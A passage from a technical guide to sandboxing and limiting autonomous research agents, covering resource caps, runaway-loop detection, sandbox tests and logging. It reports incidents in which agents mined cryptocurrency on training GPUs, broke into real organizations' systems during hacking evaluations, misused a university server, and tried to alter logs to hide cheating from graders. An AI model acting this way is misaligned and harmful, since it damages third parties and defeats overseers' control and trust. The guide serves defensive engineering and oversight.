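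Output can also accumulate through the sandbox's own tools. An agent on DeepSeek's DSec platform ran `yes`, which prints the same line until stopped. DSec records what commands print so that users can read it later, and Huang and colleagues report that this recording grew to tens of gigabytes. The protein-stability agent's logs are stored outside its virtual machine, so its disk quota doesn't cover them, and the harness has to limit how much output it accepts from each command.

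Time limits have to measure elapsed time, because a program stuck waiting uses almost no processor time. They also work best in layers. *CODESCIENTIST* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system from the Allen Institute for AI that writes an experiment's code, runs it and revises it in up to 25 rounds of debugging.

| | Limit per round | Limit per experiment | Average use per experiment |
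|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging rounds | – | 25 | 15.8 |
| Time | 90 minutes | 6 hours | 131 minutes |
| Cost | $1 of model calls by the experiment | $10 | $4.23 |

The limits per round alone would have let 25 rounds take up to 37.5 hours and cost up to $25, so the system also needed limits per experiment. Those alone would have let one broken script use all six hours. The system also runs a small pilot version of each experiment first, so most mistakes show up before they use much time or money.

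When a command times out, the harness has to kill every process the command started, because background processes can survive their parent. `cgroup.kill` kills every process in a cgroup, including any that start during the kill.

None of the settings above measures GPU time, which is usually counted in GPU-hours (one GPU in use for one hour). An agent that can request GPUs from a shared cluster needs a separate counter for its total GPU-hours, but an agent with a single GPU and a 24-hour time limit doesn't, because it can't use more than 24.

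### Model tokens and other paid requests

Most language models keep no memory between calls, so the harness usually sends the whole conversation again on every turn. Text length is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the first call sends 2,000, the second 4,000 and the 500th a million. The total is

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 500) = 2,000 × 500 × 501 ÷ 2 = 250.5 million tokens,

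although only a million of them are new. Twice as many turns would cost about four times as much.

At an assumed price of $3 per million input tokens, 500 turns would cost about $750, and the agent's $300 would run out around turn 316. Many providers can cache the processed beginning of a conversation and charge less to reuse it. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the 500 turns would cost about $78, plus the cost of the model's output. The cache expires after a while, so the first call after a long training job may cost the full price.

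The harness can also summarize the conversation when it gets long. Cutting the text to 20,000 tokens whenever it reaches 200,000 reduces the total from 250 million to roughly 55 million. But the summary may omit an error message that the agent needs later, and the agent may then repeat the mistake.

In practice, too, agents use far more input tokens than output tokens. While building Scientist World, Lu and colleagues' agents took 947,056 turns and read about 220 times as many tokens as they wrote, averaging about 54,000 input tokens per turn. A cap on output tokens alone would have missed most of their token use.

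The harness should check the budget before each call. It can calculate the most the call could cost from the length of the conversation and the maximum length of the reply, and refuse the call if that exceeds the money left. If it makes several calls at once, it has to reserve the maximum cost of each one before sending it. Otherwise, each call may pass the check even though together they exceed the budget.

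Experiments may make paid requests of their own. Jansen and colleagues send these through a proxy that counts them and enforces the cost limits. An experiment's other expenses can also exceed the model's bill. Wehr and colleagues report that each of their psychology studies took about 17 hours of processing and cost about $114, while payments to the participants came to about $4,500. Any service that charges for requests therefore needs its own spending cap, enforced outside the sandbox.

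### Three kinds of runaway loop

A runaway loop uses resources without making progress and doesn't stop by itself. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) recommends a budget ceiling, a detector for lack of progress and a set of named end states, with errors never counted as success. The detector is the hardest part, because loops look different depending on what repeats.

| What repeats | Signals | Detection rule | Likely false alarm |
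|---|---|---|---|
| Code that starts copies of itself | The process tree keeps growing | More than 50 processes, after doubling in three successive 10-second readings | A program that starts its workers in stages |
| An agent that retries a failing action | Same command, same error, no changed files | Three identical attempts in a row | Checking on a long job every few minutes |
| Agents or jobs that trigger one another | Long chains of jobs or messages that no person requested | More than three generations from the original task, or more jobs than planned | A planned comparison of several hundred settings |
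| Any of these, in a form the other rules miss | Spending without new results | $30 or three hours without a completed experiment | A long period of reading papers, or one long training job |

The numbers are starting points, and the operator should adjust them after a trial run.

### Code that starts copies of itself

Suppose a script starts a copy of itself every 10 seconds, and every copy does the same. The number of processes doubles each time, reaching 128 after 70 seconds and 256 after 80, which is over Winninger's cap of 200. The script would pass a cap of 1,000 only 20 seconds later, so the operator can choose a generous cap without losing much protection. The rule in the table would flag the script after 60 seconds, when it has 64 processes.

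No person can react that fast, and reaching the cap doesn't end the loop, because the existing copies keep running and trying to start more. Other commands in the container fail because there is no room for new processes. If someone kills the copies one at a time, the remaining copies start replacements. The program that carries out the harness's commands should first use `cgroup.freeze` to pause every process in the group, and then `cgroup.kill` to kill them all. On the protein-stability agent's machine, that program can do this because it runs outside the container.

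A process cap won't catch a script in which each copy starts a successor and then exits, because there are never more than two processes at once, even if the script runs forever. To detect this, the operator can count how often the same program starts within an hour. A script that runs a short program once for each of the 300 protein structures would also produce a high count, so the operator should investigate before the script is stopped.

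### An agent that repeats a failing action

Many harnesses limit the number of turns, but this catches repetition poorly. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes agents that kept making the same call, such as reading a file that didn't exist. The system had turn limits and a counter for consecutive reads, but these reacted much too late and counted harmless uses of the same tool. The developers added a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the tool's name and exact inputs, which catches a stuck agent within three repetitions.

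*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a similar rule that compares fingerprints within a window of recent actions. This rule also catches an agent that alternates between two failing commands, which a rule for consecutive repeats would miss.

Taken literally, such rules would flag most coding agent runs. Zheng and colleagues found that agents issued the same test command at least three times in a row in 28 of 33 runs with one model and 108 of 111 with another. The longest series had 56 repeats. These repeats took up 7% of total run time with one model and 21% with the other. Many were probably normal work, since programmers also rerun tests after every change.

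The fingerprint should therefore include the result, and the count should restart whenever a relevant file changes. A test run then counts as a repeat only if it gives the same result as the previous run and no relevant file has changed in between. The harness has to remove timestamps and process IDs from the output before comparing results, or identical errors will look different.

An agent can also fail at the same thing in slightly different ways, for example by guessing a new file name each time. No fingerprint will match, so only a measure of progress can detect the loop. In Wehr and colleagues' system, agents must make a new plan when their improvement on a set of checks falls below a threshold. For the protein-stability agent, a completed experiment should count as progress even if the result is negative. If only a higher practice score counted, the agent would have a reason to overfit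 the practice tests, and a finding that an idea doesn't work would look like a runaway loop.

When a rule triggers, a warning is a simple first response. The harness can send the agent a message saying that it has run the same command three times with the same error, and suggesting that it try something else or report the problem. If the agent keeps repeating the command, the harness can refuse to run that exact command.

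Sometimes the runaway loop is in the harness. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling a model or tool without an effective limit. Their program reported 74 such loops, and manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects. In 65 cases, the loop could increase the cost of model calls.

| Pattern | Confirmed cases |
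|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 |
| Conversations between agents without a turn limit | 14 |
| Workflow loops without an effective limit | 9 |
| Messages that re-enter the same process | 7 |
| Feedback between agents, delegates or evaluators | 5 |

One virtual assistant published by NVIDIA set no limit on retries when the model returned an empty answer. Each time, the program added a request for a real answer to the conversation and called the model again. The conversation grew with each attempt, so each cost more than the last.

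Less than 1% of the projects had a confirmed case, but the study excluded loops that aren't visible in source code, such as an agent that keeps working without making progress. Common frameworks offer turn limits, but Hou and colleagues found that developers leave them out, set them badly or put them in the wrong place. For example, a limit on one agent's turns doesn't stop an outer program from starting that agent again. The spending counter has to cover every model call, including the harness's own retries.

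### Agents and jobs that trigger one another

Some research systems let agents create other agents, so total resource use can grow even while every agent stays within its own limits. If each agent may start three more, to a depth of five, one original agent can lead to 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 others. A depth limit ensures that the chain ends, but a separate limit on the total is needed to keep it affordable.

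Wehr and colleagues' system has depth limits. In Avalon-M1, which Zarov and colleagues built, a lead agent can employ up to eight specialists at a time, and the harness blocks any attempt to hire more. The lead agent can also fire specialists and hire replacements, so only the time limit on the whole task limits the total number it can hire.

A runaway loop is harder to recognize in a conversation between two agents, because each message is new, the process count is steady, and neither agent is making an error. The agents may thank each other or pass a decision back and forth for hours. The useful signal is the number of messages since the last new file or completed experiment. Hou and colleagues' 14 cases of unlimited conversations show that developers often don't set even a simple cap on turns.

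Jobs can form the same kind of chain without any agents. A cluster job may submit a follow-up job when it finishes, which is a normal way to continue training past a time limit. If the training always crashes, each job submits another that also crashes. Detecting this requires labeling every job with the run that started it and the number of jobs before it in the chain. The scheduler has to copy the label to each new job, because a bug in the code that submits the jobs could reset it.

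### When a healthy run looks stuck

Low activity does not reliably indicate failure. Most of DSec's sandboxes are nearly idle while their agents wait for the language model. A five-hour GPU training run for a protein model may produce no new turns, no language-model costs and little processor load while working as the operator intended.

DSec ends abandoned sandboxes with two timers, one limiting a sandbox's lifetime and the other limiting how long it may stay idle. Huang and colleagues' sample program sets the idle limit to 300 seconds. This suits short coding tasks, whose sandboxes typically last about 17 minutes. But if the timer counted only commands from the harness, it would end every training job the protein-stability agent ran after five minutes. An idle rule for research should end a sandbox only after an hour with no new commands, no processor activity and no GPU activity.

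DSec also pauses sandboxes that are idle because their training job has lost its GPUs. It moves their memory to disk and resumes them at the next request, so a mistaken pause causes a delay but loses no work.

During long jobs, Scientist World saves the latest log at set intervals and wakes the agent, which can let the job continue, cancel it or change its plan. These reviews catch jobs that are running but have clearly failed, for example because a data path is wrong or the training error is growing. If the agent doesn't answer in time, the job continues. This default is reasonable as long as a separate limit bounds the total, because stopping the job could lose hours of good work over a missed message.

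### Work that runs outside the sandbox

A cgroup measures resource use only for the processes it contains. If the agent's script submits 100 jobs to a cluster's scheduler, they run on other machines, and the sandbox's resource use hardly changes. If the script rents a cloud server, the server keeps costing money after the operator deletes the sandbox. Containers that an agent starts through the host's Docker service also run outside its cgroup. Database queries can also use other organizations' computers. For example, UniProt runs identifier-mapping jobs on its own machines, which is one reason the proxy limits the rate of requests.

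This indirect resource abuse can be unintentional. An agent comparing 100 settings may reasonably submit 100 jobs without information about their cost or who else is waiting for the machines.

The simplest remedy is to give the agent no credentials for clusters or clouds. If it needs more computing power than its sandbox has, the system can submit the jobs for it. In Scientist World, a job goes through five steps:

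1. The agent ends its turn by writing a short file that requests a job and the number of GPUs.
2. A program called Nexus, which the agent can't change, checks the request against the project's remaining GPU-hours, the amount it may use at once, the kinds of machine it may use and the time limit for one job.
3. If the request passes, Nexus sends it to the shared machines. Otherwise, it refuses the job.
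4. The agent makes no model calls while the job runs, apart from the periodic reviews. The system wakes it with the logs when the job ends.
5. Nexus subtracts the time used from the budget. It doesn't charge for work that a machine failure interrupted.

When the budget runs out, the agent can't submit more jobs and has to finish with the results it has.

Lu and colleagues used this system to turn 1,000 papers into research tasks, which took 239,506 jobs. Each paper could use up to 70 GPU-hours, but half used 0.4 or less. Together they used 2,286 GPU-hours, about 3% of what the caps allowed. A generous cap therefore leaves room for the few papers that need more without adding much to total use. But a paper that should need 0.4 GPU-hours could use 175 times that before the cap stopped it, so the periodic reviews are important for catching problems earlier.

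Under budgeted submission, the agent can't start a job and watch it second by second, and it has to describe each job in a format the system accepts. Scientist World reduces the inconvenience with a separate pool of machines for quick tests, where each job can run for up to an hour.

DSec uses nested quotas to limit agents that create more work. An authorized agent can set up a smaller project inside its own and give it part of the quota, but the smaller project can never exceed the limits of the larger one. The original quota therefore covers every level of projects the agents create. Each machine also checks its own free capacity before it accepts a new sandbox, so a mistake in the quotas is less likely to overload it.

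### Cryptocurrency mining during training at Alibaba

Quotas don't show what an agent does with the resources it is allowed to use. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on Alibaba's agent model ROME, describes the agent using its GPUs for something other than its task.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and some like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing large numbers of calculations. The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs.

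The team then compared the times of the alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs of those episodes showed that the agent itself had started the actions. It had diverted GPUs from training to mining, and in one case had opened an unauthorized connection to a machine outside Alibaba's network. The prompts included no instructions to do any of this, and the tasks didn't require it.

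The matching records are good evidence that the commands came from the agent, but they don't show why it issued them. The report attributes the behavior to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. It doesn't explain how mining could have raised the reward, so the cause remains uncertain.

In response, the team built training data with hidden security problems and examples of safe behavior. This may make such actions rarer, but it doesn't change the conditions that allowed them. The problem hadn't shown up in the training curves. The servers could connect to outside machines that the work didn't require, and nobody was comparing GPU use with the jobs that were supposed to be running.

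A cap on GPU-hours would not have helped much, because the GPUs were already assigned to the run. Records of the agent's tool calls could also have missed the mining. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) points out that such records contain only what each tool reports, so they would not show GPU use that began inside a shell command. The operator has to measure GPU activity directly and match it to known jobs. A GPU that is busy when no job is running is worth checking immediately, although the cause may simply be a process left over from a crashed experiment.

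A network allowlist would have blocked the outside connections. A miner that can't contact other computers normally earns nothing, though this one might still have used the GPU. The firewall helped mainly because it ran outside the agent's environment and somebody read its alerts.

### The protein-stability agent's limits

The protein-stability agent has a whole virtual machine, so its limits can be generous within the totals the operator has already chosen.

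| Resource | Limit | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | 8 cores | Virtual machine |
| Memory | Slows at 56 GB, kills at 60 GB | Container's cgroup |
| Processes and threads | 1,000 | Container's cgroup |
| Disk writes | 200 MB a second | Host |
| Disk space | 180 GB for the workspace | Quota inside the virtual machine |
| Recorded output | 10 MB per command | Harness |
| Elapsed time | 24 hours in all, 10 minutes for an ordinary command, 6 hours for a training job | Harness |
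| GPU | One card, so at most 24 GPU-hours | Virtual machine and the 24-hour clock |
| Model calls | $300 and 1,500 turns, with a summary at 200,000 tokens | Harness |
| Other paid requests, cluster jobs, cloud servers, further agents | None | No credentials or tools for them |
| Inactivity | One hour without commands, processor activity or GPU activity | Harness |

The virtual machine has 64 GB of memory and 200 GB of disk, so the container's limits leave 4 GB of memory and 20 GB of disk for the operating system and the program that receives the harness's commands. That program also gets a higher processor priority than the container. Otherwise, it might respond too slowly to stop a script that keeps all eight cores busy.

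With the limit on disk writes, even the script that saves a checkpoint at every step takes 15 minutes to fill the workspace, so the warning about disk growth has time to work. The limit hardly affects normal training, since writing a 500 MB checkpoint takes 2.5 seconds.

An agent that took over the virtual machine's kernel could remove the limits inside it, but the limits enforced from outside on the machine's size, writes, running time and spending would still apply. The operator would lose reliable information about the GPU, because with passthrough the host can't query the card. A meter on the physical machine's power supply would give a rough check, since a GPU mining cryptocurrency uses far more power than an idle one.

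The agent can see all of these limits and take them into account when planning. At $270, the harness sends it a message to stop starting experiments and write its report. Without that warning, the agent could run out of money in the middle of an experiment, before reporting the results it already had.

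## Testing the sandbox before and during a run

The protein-stability agent now has a virtual machine, a firewall, a proxy, protected files and a table of limits. All of these depend on settings, and a setting can be wrong or missing for months without anyone noticing. To check the settings, the operator has to run code inside the sandbox that attempts actions the sandbox should block. In July 2026, Anthropic discovered what can happen when nobody runs such a test.

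### An open connection that nobody had tested

Before Anthropic releases a model, it tests how well the model can hack. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve secret text. Irregular, an outside company, built some of these exercises.

The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the machines did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew about the access. The prompts also set no limits on where to look for the secret text. Anthropic writes that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time would each have helped reveal the problem sooner.

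Anthropic began looking for break-ins by its own models only after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. On July 23, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and started reviewing 141,006 runs in which a model could have gained internet access. By the next day, it had found six runs, the earliest from April, in which models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The two organizations that Anthropic reached first hadn't noticed anything.

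In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access that the review had missed, including a fourth incident from January 2026. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model had accidentally made its own task impossible. It tried eight times to exit, but the exercise gave it no way to do so, and it then looked for other ways to finish.

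Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. A complete firewall log would have been much easier to search, because it lists the connections directly.

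Irregular is conducting its own investigation, and METR agreed in September to an independent one, initially for eight weeks. Neither appears to have published its findings as of early December 2026. METR (2026) also did an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties.

### The configuration or the models

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning the fault lay more in the setup than in the models' goals or judgment. The models had instructions to attack, a false statement about the network and an open connection, so they didn't have to break out of anything. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), critics of the industry similarly blame such incidents in general on security lapses at the companies.

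But Anthropic also faulted the models, and its criticism became sharper in September. It now describes biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

The evidence differs between models. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company in four runs. In all four, it eventually recognized that the company was real but never stopped for that reason. It assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

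Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic edited the transcript to make a simulation less plausible, but the model's behavior barely changed until the evidence against one was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped when it realized its target was real, but it continued in most reruns. Anthropic admits that in July it relied too much on the models' stated beliefs.

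Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions on the live internet in a separate test by AISI. AISI had given it internet access on purpose, so a configuration error can't explain that case. In a later review, Anthropic found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began".

The open connection let the models reach real systems, and their reasoning explains why most of them didn't stop. For an operator, the connection is the more useful place to start. Only six of the 141,006 runs in the first review (about 1 in 23,500) led to a break-in, so a short trial of the models' behavior would probably have missed the problem. One connection attempt from inside each environment could have exposed the error before the first exercise.

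Choosing a newer model reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still makes sense if the configuration is wrong. A false statement that the model has no access gives it a reason to treat real systems as fake.

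### A probe at startup

The Arctic-SWE system checks its block on cloud metadata services every time a sandbox starts. Liu and colleagues describe a small program that tries to connect to three metadata addresses. The run continues if all three attempts fail and ends with an error if any address responds.

This probe is useful because it tests what the sandbox can do rather than how it is configured. It also runs in every sandbox, so it can catch a mistake that affects only one machine. One of the three addresses uses IPv6, the newer form of internet address. Some firewalls have separate rules for IPv6, and an operator who writes rules only for the older form, IPv4, leaves IPv6 traffic unfiltered.

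A connection can also fail for reasons unrelated to the firewall. A workstation in the research group's office has no metadata service, so the probe would pass there even with the firewall off. It would also pass if the network were down. The operator therefore needs a target that would certainly answer, such as a small web server outside the group's network. If an unrestricted machine can reach the server and the sandbox can't, the sandbox's network rules are probably working.

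### The test procedure

The tests have to run where the agent's code runs, under the same account and through the same tools. In Claude Code, for example, a user can run a command directly by typing it after an exclamation mark, but Anthropic warns that such commands usually run outside the sandbox. To test the sandbox, the user has to ask Claude to run the command. Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages also ignores the sandbox's list of allowed domains, so a command-line test doesn't cover that tool.

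For the protein-stability agent, the harness can run the tests in the agent's container before it sends the agent its task:

1. **Forbidden destinations must fail.** The script tries the outside test server by name and by both kinds of address, directly and through the proxy. It then tries the group's file server and the metadata addresses. The operator checks that the test server's log shows no visit.
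2. **Approved destinations must work.** The script makes one small request of each kind that the study needs and compares the answer with a stored one. A success code isn't enough, because the Protein Data Bank's GraphQL interface returns "OK" even for a query with an error.
3. **Protected files must refuse writes.** The script tries to create a new file next to the protected ones. Overwriting a real file would damage it if the protection turned out to be missing. For files that the agent shouldn't even read, the operator can put a unique marker in each one and have the script search every readable file for it.
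4. **Each resource limit must trigger.** The script deliberately uses too much of each resource, and the harness checks that the right limit stops it.

Some limits, such as 24 hours of runtime or $300 of spending, are too slow or expensive to reach in a test. The operator can instead set the time limit to two minutes and the budget to one cent on a test copy. This checks that the mechanism works but not that the real limits are set correctly, so the harness should also read back the real values when the run starts.

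After each resource test, the harness should send an ordinary command to the virtual machine. If the program that receives commands there no longer responds, the limit has protected the host but left the operator without control of the virtual machine.

### Failing closed

A test is useful only if a failure leads to some action. A system fails closed if it does not run when a protection is missing or broken, and fails open if it continues without the protection.

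By default, Claude Code fails open, running commands unsandboxed if its sandbox can't start. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a warning that the newer documentation no longer mentions, but the default is the same, and the release notes from October 30 to November 10, 2026 list no change to it. A warning would be of little use in an overnight run.

Three settings change this behavior:

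```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

The first setting turns on the sandbox, which is off by default. The second causes a fatal error if the sandbox is missing, and the third disables retries outside it. Commands the user lists under `excludedCommands` can still run outside the sandbox, so that list should be empty for an unattended run.

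Failing open is convenient for a developer who is present, and who would rather see a warning than spend an afternoon fixing a missing package. Failing closed is clearly better for an unattended agent, since a run that doesn't start only delays the work by one night. The test script should also fail closed. If it crashes, times out or returns no result, the harness should treat this as a failed test and not start the agent.

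### When to repeat the tests

A passed test applies only to the configuration tested. The operator should rerun the full set of tests after any change, including ordinary updates, to the firewall, proxy, virtual machine image, GPU driver, harness or list of tools. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, for instance, the default security policy prevents bubblewrap from creating its isolated environment until an administrator adds an exception.

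Updates can also change what a setting does. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a project's settings file could override a user's setting that forbade commands outside the sandbox. An operator who had tested the setting in one project could therefore have been unprotected in another project that overrode it.

The protein-stability agent's allowlist may change during the run if a person approves a request for another host. The harness should then repeat the network tests before telling the agent about the new host. It can also retry the forbidden connections every hour from the virtual machine, outside the agent's container, so the agent can't easily tamper with the results. The harness shouldn't repeat the memory and disk tests during a run because they could destroy hours of work.

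These tests check known escape routes. To look for unknown ones, Anthropic asks its evaluation partners to have the model under test examine the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. The model must stop and report if it succeeds. A person supervises closely, the sandbox has no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds it. Partners should do this at length, because they may later run an evaluation thousands of times.

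A small research group can easily do the first half by asking a model to review its firewall rules and container settings. It should attempt the second half only if it has a spare machine and someone to watch.

As part of hardening its research infrastructure, OpenAI plans to run automated security tests regularly and fix any flaws they find. The tests have to be regular because, in the July incident, agents found another way out a day after the company had repaired its package mirror and resumed its evaluations. An automated test of the repaired flaw would have passed, so the tests also have to search for new flaws in every service that a sandbox can reach.

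### Environments that someone else runs

When Anthropic scanned its recent internal evaluations, it found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none led to a break-in elsewhere. But it had paid the least attention to evaluations by outside companies. It says it had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment.

Anthropic now asks every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow a common set of practices. By default, the sandbox has no internet access and can connect only to the model's API, and the API keys are kept outside it. The organization has to verify this setup before every evaluation, confirm that the task is solvable, state in the prompt what is off limits, and monitor the run as it happens.

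These rules are sensible, but a written commitment may not prevent another misunderstanding, since each company can believe that the other has closed the connection. It is safer if the customer supplies the probe. The contractor runs it inside the environment, and the customer's harness sends the model no tasks until it receives a passing result. A research group that rents a GPU server can do the same instead of assuming that the provider's network controls work as described.

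### Pass or fail for the protein-stability agent

The tests marked "every start" should take a minute or two. The others run on a copy of the virtual machine after a change.

| Test | Passes if | When |
|---|---|---|
| Connect directly to the outside test server by name, IPv4 and IPv6 | Every attempt fails, and the server's log shows no visit | Every start |
| Request the test server through the proxy | The proxy refuses and logs the reason | Every start |
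| Connect to the group's file server and the metadata addresses | Nothing answers | Every start |
| Request a known record from UniProt, the Protein Data Bank and Semantic Scholar | Each answer matches the stored one | Every start |
| Create a file on the disk with the training measurements | The system reports a read-only disk | Every start |
| Search for the markers in the held-out measurements, official grader and logs | The script finds none | Every start |
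| Send UniProt a request with a forbidden method | The proxy refuses | After a change |
| Make the proxy's log unavailable | The proxy refuses every request | After a change |
| Use more than 60 GB of memory | The script slows down from 56 GB, and the kernel kills it at 60 GB | After a change |
| Start 1,100 processes | The kernel refuses to go above 1,000 | After a change |
| Reserve 190 GB in the workspace | The quota stops it at 180 GB | After a change |
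| Write 4 GB to disk | Writing takes about 20 seconds | After a change |
| Print 20 MB of text | The harness keeps no more than 10 MB | After a change |
| Exceed a shortened time limit with a background process running | Both the command and the background process end | After a change |
| Make a model call with a budget of one cent | The harness refuses to send it | After a change |
| Report a missing file when nobody is available to answer | The run can end as "blocked: missing input" | After a change |

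The run should not start if any test fails. This includes the test in the last row, because an agent that can't stop has more reason to look for another way to finish. The model in Anthropic's fourth incident had no working exit.

Passing every test doesn't prove that the virtual machine or the proxy has no unknown flaws. Repeated failed escape attempts provide only limited evidence. If a model fails to escape in 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, if each of the group's 40 agents tried once, the chance that at least one would escape is about 70%.

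The tests also can't show that an agent will behave well at a destination it is allowed to use. @IT's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) describes a case from Anthropic's October review of runs that were intentionally given internet access. Claude Mythos Preview was working on a scientific analysis and tried a public tool on a university's website. When the tool returned an error, the model found an unauthorized way to run its calculation on the university's server. Anthropic has since cut off internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its safeguards and monitoring work.

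If that university had been on the protein-stability agent's allowlist, every test in the table could have passed. The proxy's rules on paths and methods might have blocked the requests, but if they hadn't, the only sign of trouble would have been in the log.

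## Recording activity, handling alerts and stopping a run

A proxy log can show that an agent misused a permitted site, but it only helps if it records the right details, the agent can't alter it and somebody acts on it. The first of these conditions to fail in OpenAI's July 2026 incident was action by staff, who had strong evidence of trouble on June 27 but let the run continue.

### What to record

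Whatever carries out or checks an action should also record it, outside the virtual machine wherever possible.

| Record | What it should contain | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | The exact command, start and end times, output | Harness |
| File changes | Diffs of text files; size and hash of large files | Harness |
| Network requests | Time, full URL, method, amount of data, allowed or refused | Proxy, and the firewall for traffic that bypasses it |
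| Resource use | Processor, memory, disk, processes, GPU power, spending | Container's cgroup, host, harness |
| Model output | Every reply, any reasoning the provider returns, and every summary that replaced older text | Harness |
| Changes to the controls | Old and new values, the time, who approved the change | Host and harness |

The last row is easy to forget. If someone adds a host to the allowlist and nobody records it, a reader of the log can't tell whether a later request to that host was legitimate. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how aviation investigators sort causes into four levels, from the unsafe act up to the organization's processes. A transcript of the agent's actions mostly covers the lowest level.

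The harness should send each log entry to a separate machine that accepts new entries but offers no way to change or delete old ones. Airlock, which runs the supervisor in a separate protected virtual machine, also logs each new encrypted connection before opening it. Abdollahi and colleagues designed its log so that earlier entries stay intact even if an attacker later takes over the supervisor.

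Some of OpenAI's agents tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the automatic grader. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool use, but none changed the logs that its graders and monitors read.

Storage is rarely a reason to record less. If the protein-stability agent ran one command on each of its 1,500 turns and each printed the maximum of 10 MB that the harness keeps per command, the output would fill 15 GB.

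### Joining records by run

Each layer records only part of what happened, so every log entry from a run needs the same run number. The harness assigns the number before the agent starts, and the agent cannot change it. Since the proxy identifies requests by virtual machine, the operator also needs a table of which run used which machine, with start and end times. All the clocks must agree to within about a second.

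Podala Narasimha recommends a single trace that connects each request to the model calls, tool calls, system actions and approvals that followed from it. For the protein-stability agent, a few seconds of such a trace might look like this:

| Time | Source | Entry for run 147 |
|---|---|---|
| 02:14:05 | Harness | The model asks to run a new script, `fetch.py` |
| 02:14:06 | Harness | Diff: 40 new lines, which mention only UniProt |
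| 02:14:09 | Proxy | Allowed: one request to UniProt |
| 02:14:10 | Proxy | Refused: one request to an unlisted host |
| 02:14:12 | Harness | The script ends normally |

The diff shows that the host doesn't appear in the script, so a package the script imported probably made the refused request, perhaps to report usage statistics. The request could look like an escape attempt to an operator who saw only the proxy's log. With the diff, the operator can check the package instead of stopping the run.

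Even a joined trace doesn't show what a script calculated in memory, and it can't establish why the model chose an action.

### The alerts before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents that later broke into Hugging Face. The table combines information from the technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The rules in the last column are suggestions made with hindsight.

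| Date | What OpenAI knew or had on record | Rule that would have stopped the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Pause any run that reaches the internet without permission, and tell the security team |
| June 27 | An alert reported a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to find services that answer. Responders traced it to the hacking test and found the message board | Pause any run that probes machines outside its task |
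| July 4–5 | The package mirror failed. Responders found an unauthorized account and signs that someone had administrator control | Keep the tests off until someone can explain how the agents got in and what else they used |
| July 7 | The tests resumed on a rebuilt mirror. Its records from the day before included three failed attempts to reach outside addresses | Don't restart while anything is still probing the repaired service |
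| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again. OpenAI reports no alert | Page someone at the mirror's first connection to an unapproved site |
| July 19 | An alert at 12:03 UTC reported unusual activity by accounts linked to the mirror | Pause within 30 minutes unless someone shows that the alert is false |

On June 27, the responders had the most important facts, including that agents were using the mirror to communicate and to reach other machines. The on-call staff still advised that the run didn't need to be stopped, and OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. In a test of hacking ability, a port sweep may look like part of the exercise, so a rule should depend on what the agent is probing as well as how it is probing.

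OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July 5 response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that a team saw the board more than once and chose not to halt the work or report the board to more senior staff. OpenAI now says it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

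The agents had internet access for more than 11 days before the July 19 alert, which concerned their activity on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI reports no alert about the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 on July 19, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents gained control of the machine hosting the mirror and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that raised the alert.

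### OpenAI's 30-minute rules

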